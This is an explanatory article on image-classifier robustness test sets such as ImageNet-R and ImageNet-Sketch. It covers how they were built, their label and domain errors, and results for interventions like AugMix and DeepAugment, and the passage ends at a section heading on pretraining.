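# ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Related Datasets: Testing What Makes Image Classifiers Robust

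## Image classifiers, distribution shift and the claims in dispute by 2020

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are sets of pictures that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. ImageNet-R covers a wider range of renditions, including paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, embroidery and other depictions that are not ordinary photographs of the object. Most classifiers learn from photographs, so these sets measure how far accuracy falls on pictures unlike the training data. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built several such test sets, including others made up of blurry photographs and pictures of shop fronts and clothing. They used them to test rival claims about what makes a classifier robust, meaning that it stays accurate when the pictures change.

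### ImageNet and how researchers score a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture, computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne", and outputs the class with the highest score. Nearly all the classifiers in this dispute are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns and pass the results to further layers of filters that detect larger patterns. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in the filters, one batch of labelled images at a time, until the right class tends to score highest. In names such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, "ResNet" is a family of designs and the number is how many layers the network has. ResNet-50 is the usual point of comparison.

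The labelled images usually come from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Its makers gathered candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to select those showing the right object. Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the instructions asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." The training set therefore contains many photographs of goldfish but few, if any, drawings of them.

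Researchers test a network on images it did not train on. Top-1 error is the share of those images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, and it is about 24% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy on test images collected by the same process as the training images is called in-distribution accuracy. It is a good guide to how the network will do on other images only if those images resemble ImageNet.

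### Synthetic and natural shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training images and test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) sort shifts by how the test images were produced. A shift is synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. The subject of the picture does not matter, so a painting found on Flickr counts as natural.

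The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. To calculate a network's score, called the mean corruption error, they divided its total top-1 error across the five severities of each corruption by AlexNet's total, then averaged the 15 ratios and expressed the result as a percentage. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

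Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how much each network's error rose above its error on clean images, again relative to AlexNet. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. The newer network made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because it made fewer mistakes on all images. Much of the later argument was about whether to call that kind of improvement robustness.

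ImageNetV2 is an example of natural shift, although its makers were trying to avoid a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They took Flickr images uploaded in a similar period, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, and told the workers, as ImageNet had, to avoid drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, a rough measure of how plainly it shows its class. The group mixed some original ImageNet images into the grids to estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each class, then drew ten new images per class to match that spread, 10,000 in all.

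Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of networks, with the best dropping from 83% to 72%. The most recent networks did not lose the most, as they should have if years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the old scores. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Accuracy depended heavily on how the images were chosen. When the group instead took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy was about 2 points above the original.

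Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. A selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool holds many more unclear images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr image with an estimated frequency of, say, 75% is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same estimate to be an unclear image that scored high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins to two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and be wrongly matched.

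New measurements supported this. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher in the original measurement (73% against 71%). After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. By this estimate, most of the drop comes from images that people are also less likely to match to the label, so ImageNetV2 is a weaker example of networks failing where humans have no trouble.

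### Four claims about what helps

By 2020 researchers had proposed several interventions, meaning changes to a model, its training or its data intended to improve robustness. Basart and colleagues set out four claims about them as hypotheses to test: that larger models, self-attention, diverse data augmentation and pretraining on more data each help.

The case for larger models came mainly from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a mean corruption error of 68.2 for ResNeXt-50 and 62.2 for the deeper ResNeXt-101. Their top-1 error on clean images differed by only 1.9 points, and the larger network's accuracy also fell less from clean to corrupted images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, reached a similar conclusion about adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes computed to make a network fail. When they trained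 networks only on such images, going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points. In ordinary training, the same increase in depth raised accuracy on clean images by 0.5 points.

This second result is about networks trained to resist attacks and then tested against them, which is a very different task from recognising a toy or a painting. But later work on attacks agrees with it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size cut the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data.

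Self-attention modules are add-ons that let a network use information from the whole image, whereas an ordinary filter covers only a small patch. The evidence that they help came from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tested Squeeze-and-Excitation, a module that summarises the whole image and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken each filter's output. Adding it to a ResNeXt-101 improved accuracy by less than 1 point on ordinary images of the same classes and by about 10 points on ImageNet-A. Adding it to a ResNet-50 reduced mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 68.2.

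The 10-point gain on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret because the test's photographs were chosen based on one network's mistakes. Taori and colleagues later found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbs steeply for networks above that level. A modest general improvement can therefore produce a large gain on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-C figure does not have this problem and is probably better evidence.

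Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images as well as the originals. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report that a single kind of alteration often makes networks more accurate on some corruptions and less accurate on others. Training with random noise improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. They explain this difference in terms of spatial frequency. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and contrast changes affect broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies). A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad areas, so it becomes less accurate when those change.

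If that is right, training on a varied mix of alterations should avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment, a mix of image operations that an algorithm had selected to improve ordinary accuracy, did help on nearly all the corruptions. But the frequency account does not explain every result. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, so they are only indirect evidence about ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that adding "stylized" training images, in which a style-transfer program had replaced the original textures with those of artworks, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3.

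Pretraining means training first on a larger dataset and then adapting the network to the task at hand. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared two networks with the same ResNeXt-101 design. One was trained only on ImageNet, while Facebook had pretrained the other on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels before adapting it to ImageNet. Mean corruption error was 66.6 for the first network and 51.7 for the second, a far bigger difference than in ordinary accuracy (79.3% against 82.2%). Since the design was the same, the extra data must account for the result. But Instagram images differ from ImageNet's in content as well as number, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Basart and colleagues also credit the claim that pretraining improves robustness to a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika.

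### Two hypotheses that cut across the claims

All four claims leaned heavily on tests with synthetic corruptions or attacks. Two broader hypotheses bear on how much that evidence is worth.

One hypothesis is that convolutional networks rely too much on texture, such as fur, scales or weave, and too little on shape, and that this makes them fragile. Geirhos and colleagues proposed this in 2019, after finding that networks mostly went by texture when an image combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. The hypothesis would explain why stylized training images help, because they make texture useless as a clue. If it is right, ordinary networks should also do badly on renditions such as a line drawing of a dog, which keeps the shape but loses the fur, and augmentation that disrupts texture should make them do better.

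The other hypothesis is that gains on synthetic tests do not carry over to real images. Basart and colleagues attribute it to *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*, a manuscript that Taori and colleagues had circulated from late 2019, and state flatly that synthetic interventions, including diverse augmentation, do not help under natural shift. Taori and colleagues' 2020 paper is more guarded. It compares 204 models and reports "often little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shift after accounting for differences in ordinary accuracy, with larger and more diverse training data as the main exception. There was an earlier hint of this in Hendrycks and colleagues' results on ImageNet-A, where training on stylized images, which had greatly helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy only from 1.3% to 2.1%.

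The two hypotheses are in some tension because the evidence for texture bias came from artificially altered images. If results on synthetic images don't carry over to real ones, correcting texture bias might not help with real images.

The test sets available at the time could not show which of these claims was right. ImageNet-C changes one known thing at a time, but every change is synthetic, so it cannot show whether a gain carries over to natural changes. ImageNetV2 uses natural photographs, but Recht and colleagues could not say what made them harder. They suggested object size, colour filters and unusual poses as possible causes. ImageNet-A mixes bad weather, hidden objects and misleading backgrounds. Basart and colleagues wrote that natural shifts often change the time, camera, location and other factors together, in unknown ways.

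If an augmentation method improves accuracy on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNetV2, its gains on synthetic images might not carry over to unmodified ones. Alternatively, the method may reduce reliance on texture, but this makes no difference on ImageNetV2 because its photographs have much the same textures as ImageNet's. To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed unmodified images whose textures were plainly different from those in the training data.

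## How the test sets were built and what each one varies

ImageNet-Sketch, the earliest of the new sets, was built to test a training method. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to penalise a network for relying on small patches of an image, such as a bit of fur. Testing it required pictures in which such patches reveal little about the class. Three earlier sketch collections covered 7, 125 and 345 classes, but Wang and colleagues wanted one that matched ImageNet in classes and size.

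The images in ImageNet-Sketch come from Google Images searches for "sketch of" plus the name of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, limited to black-and-white pictures. From 100 results per class, irrelevant images and those showing a similar but different class were deleted by hand. The target was 50 images per class, the same as in ImageNet's ordinary test set, for 50,000 in all. Where a class fell short, flipped and rotated copies of its remaining drawings were added.

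The classes are the same as in ImageNet, but almost everything about how the pictures look changes. A drawing has no colour, little surface texture and often no background, and the artist may have simplified or exaggerated the shape. Any of these differences could explain why a network does badly on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the later debate was about texture, but colour could matter too. Wang and colleagues also tried their method on PACS, a smaller dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The method's advantage over earlier ones was clearest on the sketches, the only part of PACS without colour.

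Wang and colleagues do not give the number of copies. A network that recognises a drawing will usually recognise its mirror image, so copies add little information, and results for the classes that needed them depend on fewer distinct drawings than images. Rotated copies also add a change unrelated to sketching. When Basart and colleagues reused the drawings, they also found that some images were completely black and that the "pirate ship" class contained the wrong pictures. They do not explain the wrong pictures, but ImageNet's full name for the class is "pirate, pirate ship", and a search for sketches of a pirate would mostly return people.

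### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. Basart and colleagues collected most of them from Flickr by searching for class names combined with kinds of rendition, such as "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers then used a modified version of ImageNetV2's selection interface to pick out the images that fit the class, such as renditions of a lighthouse from a search for "lighthouse cartoon". Finally, graduate students checked by hand that every image had a single, correct label.

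To justify such a test, Basart and colleagues cite research showing that people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, and that some other primates can recognise shapes in drawings. They report no human score on ImageNet-R, so the checks by workers and students are the main evidence that people can recognise what its images show.

ImageNet-R uses only 200 ImageNet classes, for several reasons. Renditions of some objects are hard to find. Flickr has many paintings and plush toys of strawberries, for example, but few renditions of radiators. Other classes, such as "triceratops", already consist largely of renditions in ImageNet, so they would not test anything new. Annotators would also have struggled to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Leaving out such pairs reduces wrong labels and means that the mistakes a network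 does make are usually glaring.

The resulting list leans towards things that people like to draw, sew and turn into toys. By a count of the published list, 112 of the 200 classes (56%) are animals, including 31 dog breeds, compared with about 40% of ImageNet's classes. A few pairs are still hard to tell apart, such as toy and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, and a cartoon seldom shows size. Objects that people draw often may also have more distinctive outlines. If so, a method that teaches a network to use shape could look better on ImageNet-R than it would on all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Sketch, which covers every class, is a partial check on this.

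ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are not independent checks, because ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Basart and colleagues added the drawings for ImageNet-R's classes, leaving out the mirrored copies, the black images and the pirate ships. At about 50 per class, these drawings could make up as many as 10,000 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images. When a method improves accuracy on both sets, part of the agreement comes from the drawings they share.

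A shorter class list also makes the task easier. ResNet-50's top-1 error on ordinary photographs drops from about 24% to about 8%. Basart and colleagues therefore compare each network's error on ImageNet-R with its error on ordinary test images from the same 200 classes, which they call ImageNet-200. This keeps the classes fixed but does not isolate one kind of visual change, since the renditions differ from photographs in different ways. A cartoon has flat areas of colour, embroidery replaces fur with thread, and a photograph of a plastic toy still has real light and shadow. This variety makes it harder to do well with a method that works only for line drawings, but a single error rate for the whole set does not show which renditions a method helped with.

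### Shop fronts, clothing and blurry photographs

Basart argues in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that test sets that mix several changes rule out controlled experiments. Suppose a network trained on recent photographs of North American shops does badly on older photographs of French shops taken with a different camera. The drop could come from the age of the pictures, the country, the camera or some combination. If three test sets each change one of these and keep the other two as they were in training, the drop on each set is an estimate of that attribute's effect. Researchers can also see which attribute a training method helps with. These test sets cannot measure combined effects, since none of them changes two attributes at once.

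To build StreetView StoreFronts, Basart and colleagues used an object-detection model to crop shop fronts from Google StreetView images. Machine-learning models and human annotators then matched each shop front to the business type in its Google Maps listing. Merging types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies, left 20 classes, including bakeries, banks, car washes and dentists. The 200,000 training images and an ordinary test set of 10,000 show shops in the US, Mexico or Canada in 2019, photographed with a "new" camera system. Each of the other four test sets changes one attribute: the year to 2018, the year to 2017, the country to France, or the camera to an "old" system. The main paper gives 10,000 images for each of these four sets, but the supplement lists 8,195 for the camera set and 9,788 for France. The supplement also labels the shifted camera "new", presumably by mistake.

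Changing one recorded attribute can change many visual features or hardly any. French shops have different architecture and shop-front design, and presumably different words on the signs. For year and camera, Basart and colleagues found no conspicuous and consistent visual difference from the training images. A method that looks stable across years may therefore have been tested on almost no visual change.

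The biggest problem with StoreFronts is that other researchers cannot rerun the tests, check the labels or try newer networks on the same images. Basart and colleagues could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, and Basart adds that they were unable to release the data publicly. Because of the time limit, they tested data augmentation on StoreFronts but not larger models, self-attention or pretraining. Someone with access to StreetView could build a similar set from the published description, but the attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set showed that small differences in how people select images can change accuracy by several points. Findings from StoreFronts therefore deserve less weight than findings from ImageNet-R.

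DeepFashion Remixed applies the same idea to clothing. Basart and colleagues took an existing dataset, DeepFashion2, which records how each garment appears in the photograph. They used four of these attributes:

- **Size** is how much of the image the garment takes up.
- **Occlusion** is how much of the garment is hidden from the camera.
- **Viewpoint** is whether the camera sees the garment from the front, from the side or back, or not being worn at all.
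- **Zoom** is how far the photographer zoomed in.

All 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, with medium occlusion, from the side or back, and with no zoom. Eight shifted test sets each change one of these attributes, with two sets per attribute: small and large garments, slight and heavy occlusion, front views and unworn clothes, and medium and large zoom. These attributes tend to change together in ordinary photographs, because zooming in on a shirt makes it larger in the frame and may cut part of it off. Choosing images that differ only in zoom separates its effect from the others, as far as three-level ratings allow.

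The task in DeepFashion Remixed is to name every type of clothing in the picture, out of 13, so an image can have several correct labels. This makes scores hard to compare directly with top-1 error on the other datasets. Basart and colleagues name nine test sets (eight shifted and one ordinary) but give only eight sizes, so it is not clear which size belongs to which. The reported sizes range from 480 to 42,640 images. On a set of 480, a difference of a few points between two methods could easily be chance.

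StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed come with their own training images, and a researcher has to train a network on these before testing it. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Real Blurry Images use ImageNet's classes, so anyone can download an existing ImageNet network and test it on them without further training.

Real Blurry Images, the simplest of the five, has 1,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet classes. Basart and colleagues found them by searching Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry". The dataset is a check on ImageNet-C, which includes artificial defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. If networks that classify artificially blurred images accurately also do well on these photographs, the artificial test is a useful guide to at least one real problem.

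The comparison is loose because Real Blurry Images, unlike ImageNet-C, has no sharp version of each picture, and blurry pictures may show different things, in different light, than sharp ones. Basart and colleagues report one score for the whole set, without separating motion blur from poor focus. They also describe no filtering by workers or students like that used for ImageNet-R. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 50% can be off by about 3 points either way by chance alone, so only fairly large differences between networks are meaningful.

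Researchers often report results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as well. ObjectNet, from 2019, consists of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, following instructions that varied the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Like ImageNet-R, it covers 200 classes, and human annotators checked that each photograph clearly shows a single object.

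### Photographs among the renditions

A set of renditions should not contain ordinary photographs, since a network could recognise those without handling any shift. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by hand, labelling 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets as natural, a rendition or ambiguous. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it was mixed or unclear.

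The table gives their labels for five of the sets, along with the size of each set before and after they cleaned it.

| Test set | Natural (per 1,000) | Rendition (per 1,000) | Ambiguous (per 1,000) | Full size | Size after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test images | 934 | 16 | 50 | 50,000 | 17,864 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 | 30,000 | 15,847 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 | 50,889 | 34,564 |
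| ImageNet-A | 974 | 7 | 19 | 7,500 | 3,244 |
| ObjectNet | 917 | 2 | 81 | 18,574 | 9,347 |

(The count of 50,889 for ImageNet-Sketch is slightly higher than the 50,000 that Wang and colleagues describe.)

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that at least 5% of the images in many test sets, including ImageNet-R, come from the wrong domain. But when they labeled a sample of ImageNet-R by hand, only 2.2% of it was natural. The higher figure seems to come from a pair of classifiers that they trained to sort images automatically. These put 9.75% of ImageNet-R in the natural class at the default setting and 3.56% at a much stricter one. The hand count is the better estimate, because the classifiers make many mistakes at the default setting. About a fifth of the validation images they marked as natural were something else, and that share is probably even larger in ImageNet-R, where real photographs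 are rare.

Another 11.9% of the ImageNet-R sample was ambiguous, far more than in ImageNet-Sketch. Much of this may come from the texture rule. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count a tattoo as ambiguous if much of the person's hand or back is visible, and a sculpture if it stands among real objects. Basart and colleagues deliberately searched for tattoos and sculptures. The two groups disagree about what counts as a rendition, so these images are not necessarily collection errors.

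The hand labels also have limits. A rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and a person then confirmed or changed it. One annotator labelled the project's web images at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour, or about one every four or five seconds. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the web images, and the majority agreed with the original label 93% of the time. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report no such check for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

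If 2.2% is about right, the effect on published results is small. ResNet-50 recognises about 92% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and about 36% of ImageNet-R, so the stray photographs raise its ImageNet-R score by a little over 1 point. They raise other networks' scores by similar amounts, so they hardly affect comparisons between methods.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made cleaned versions of the test sets by keeping only images that their classifiers sorted with high confidence. The cleaned ImageNet-R has all 200 classes but only 53% of the images. Since 86% of the hand-labelled sample were renditions, cleaning must have removed thousands of genuine renditions along with the photographs. The remaining renditions are probably the most obvious ones, with the flattest textures, so the cleaned set is purer but less varied than the original. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch lost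 about a third of its images and nine of its classes.

### Wrong labels

Images in these test sets can have the wrong class label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had a team of trained annotators relabel all 50,000 of ImageNet's ordinary test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they did not relabel the images but estimated the number of wrong labels from the answers of two models. These were GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, and SigLIP2-g, which matches images to text.

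For ImageNet-Sketch, the two models gave the same answer on 33,120 images, and that answer contradicted the label in 13.38% of those cases. Some of these contradictions must be the models' mistakes. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet images with corrected labels, where the models' shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. They subtracted that rate and attributed the remaining 8.64% to wrong labels, which is 2,861 images, or 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch. The same calculation gives 456 images for ImageNet-R, or 1.5%.

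Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they leave out every image on which the models disagreed. But the calculation assumes that the models make shared mistakes no more often on drawings than on ordinary ImageNet images. This is doubtful because, in the same study, both models were less accurate on the few ImageNet test images that show renditions, GPT-5.4 by about 2 points and SigLIP2-g by about 4. Some of the 2,861 contradictions may therefore be errors by the models on correctly labelled drawings. The comparison between the two test sets is more believable than either total, because ImageNet-R would be expected to have a lower error rate after graduate students checked it a second time, which was not done for ImageNet-Sketch.

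*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides a check on the method for ImageNet-A. One annotator, who saw no model answers, judged a sample of its images and found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. Volkov and colleagues' lower bound of 5.8% for ImageNet-A is consistent with that estimate. However, ImageNet-A consists of photographs, so this is little evidence of whether the method works on drawings.

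Wrong labels count against nearly every network, so they lower scores more than they change the ranking of methods. They matter most for strong models, because they make up a larger share of those models' errors. Guo also had the annotator judge images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that one strong model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Some of these pictures came from ImageNet-Sketch, and of the sketches the annotator could decide on, 34% had the wrong label.

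## Changing one thing at a time, tested on drawings and other renditions

Basart and colleagues used ImageNet-R to test all four claims in the same way. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 that had one intervention added, and checked which made fewer mistakes on renditions. For the claim about larger models, they compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with a deeper network. If nothing else differs between the two networks, the intervention must account for any change in error.

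Each network's gap is its top-1 error on ImageNet-R minus its top-1 error on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-200. The baseline misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions and 7.9% of the photographs, so its gap is 56.0 percentage points.

The main comparison tests pretraining with ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes. It tests self-attention with CBAM (Convolutional Block Attention Module). Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random number centred on 1. The adversarial training row is for a network that another group trained on adversarial examples whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 4/255 of their range.

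| Network | Error on ImageNet-200 (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) | Change in ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | – |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 | −1.1 |
| + CBAM self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 | −0.7 |
| + adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 | +4.7 |
| + speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 | −1.8 |
| + style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 | −5.4 |
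| + AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 | −5.0 |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | −6.1 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 | −10.7 |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 | −5.2 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error on renditions by 10.7 points, although the network had trained only on photographs and altered versions of them. Basart and colleagues count this as clear evidence against the hypothesis that synthetic interventions do not help with natural distribution shifts. The network still got more than half of the renditions wrong.

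ImageNet-C scores did not reliably predict these results. Speckle noise and style transfer reduced mean corruption error by similar amounts (from 76.7 to 68.3 and 69.3, respectively), but style transfer helped three times as much on renditions. ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered the error further, to 65.8, but barely helped on renditions.

AugMix and DeepAugment use no artworks and did about as well as style transfer, so a network can improve by 5 or 6 points without training on painted textures. Style transfer may still have had an advantage, because its training images borrow textures from artworks and ImageNet-R contains paintings.

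### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

Adversarial training produced the smallest gap in the table but also the highest error on renditions. Error rose from 7.9% to 25.1% on ordinary photographs and from 63.9% to 68.6% on renditions. The gap shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points only because the network lost more accuracy on photographs than on renditions, and a program that guessed at random would have no gap.

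The gap can also widen when a network improves on both sets, which makes a small improvement look like a failure. CBAM reduced error by 0.9 points on photographs and 0.7 on renditions, so the gap grew by 0.2. Basart and colleagues count the wider gap against self-attention.

Error on renditions alone can also mislead, because a network that gets better at classifying everything will usually get better at renditions too. The ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has 5.0 points less error on renditions than the baseline, an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 1.8 points less than an ordinary ResNet-101, which has the same error on photographs as the AugMix network (7.1%). Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers error on renditions by 10.7 points from the baseline while leaving error on photographs about the same, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues make this kind of correction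 systematically, using the trend across many networks.

### Larger networks and self-attention

Adding layers reduced error on renditions in both ResNets and ResNeXts. Error fell from 63.9% with ResNet-50 to 60.7% with ResNet-101 and 58.7% with ResNet-152, and from 62.3% with ResNeXt-50 to 58.0% with ResNeXt-101. Doubling the width of the ResNeXt-101's filter groups reduced error only slightly more, to 57.5%. Depth may therefore matter more than the number of parameters, though a single comparison of widths is weak evidence.

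Tests of Squeeze-and-Excitation provide better evidence on self-attention than the CBAM row. Basart and colleagues also added this module, which had helped on ImageNet-A, to ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101. Each time, error on photographs fell slightly and error on renditions rose, by 0.3, 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively. The conclusion that self-attention does not help with renditions therefore looks right for this module. The CBAM result is too small to add much evidence either way.

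### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted to give training images more variety without ruining them. Applying many operations in a row, such as rotating an image, shifting it and reducing its number of colour levels, can soon make it unrealistic. AugMix applies only a few operations at a time and then averages the results. For each training image, the program does the following:

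1. It makes three altered copies, passing each through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations.
2. It averages the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the result with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. It repeats these steps to make a second, different mixed image.

If x is the original image, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three chains, and w₁, w₂, w₃ and m are the random weights, the mixed image is

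m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x)).

The network then computes class probabilities for the original image (p₀) and for the two mixed images (p₁ and p₂). The training algorithm minimises

L(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂).

L is the usual penalty for giving the correct class, y, a low probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three sets of probabilities differ. It is the mean distance of the three sets from their average, measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is zero if all three are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the JS term. Only the prediction for the original image is compared with the correct label. The mixed images affect training through the JS term, which rewards the network for giving the same answer when the picture changes.

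AugMix changes both the images and what the network trains to do. To find out which matters more, Hendrycks and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that leave out one part of a method at a time. On the tiny corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, a network with standard training had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on images altered by random chains reduced this to 17.0%, mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for disagreement reduced it to 11.2%. On this test, at least, most of the improvement came from changing the images. Neither group reports the same ablations on renditions.

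### DeepAugment and Noise2Net

DeepAugment, which Basart and colleagues introduced along with ImageNet-R, passes training images through a deliberately damaged neural network. It needs an image-to-image network, which takes in one picture and outputs another. They used two existing ones: EDSR, which increases the resolution of pictures, and CAE, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The procedure is as follows:

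1. The program distorts the weights of the image-to-image network, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
2. It passes an image through the network and also distorts the activations, the intermediate values that the layers compute.
3. It saves the output as a new training image with the original label.

In the published pseudocode, the program has a 5% chance of drawing new weight distortions at each image, so each set is used for about 20 images in a row. It draws new activation distortions for every image. The resulting distortions vary, but the object generally stays recognisable. Running all of ImageNet through EDSR and CAE gives two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on these together with the originals.

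Each copy helps on its own. Error on renditions was 60.3% with the EDSR copy, 58.5% with the CAE copy and 57.8% with both. (The printed gap for EDSR alone is 55.1 points, but the difference between its two error rates is 52.4.) Again, the better method on synthetic corruptions was the worse one on renditions. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, EDSR alone scored 64.0 and CAE alone scored 67.0.

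Basart and colleagues also tried a variant called Noise2Net, which uses an untrained image-to-image network. Each of its four blocks takes an input x and outputs x + ε·f(x), where f is a small network with random weights and ε is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The program draws new weights for every batch and uses different random filters on each image in the batch. With Noise2Net, error on renditions was 57.6%, about the same as with EDSR and CAE together. Using all three reduced the error to 56.0%.

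DeepAugment's benefit therefore does not seem to depend on anything EDSR and CAE had learned about pictures. Random filtering that leaves the object recognisable may be enough. But the comparison is not quite even, because Noise2Net produces new distortions throughout training, while the EDSR and CAE copies stay fixed.

AugMix and DeepAugment also seem to correct largely different mistakes. Separately, they reduced error on renditions by 5.0 and 6.1 points, and using both reduced it by 10.7, nearly the sum. The combination reduced the error of ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

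### Pretraining and the Instagram result

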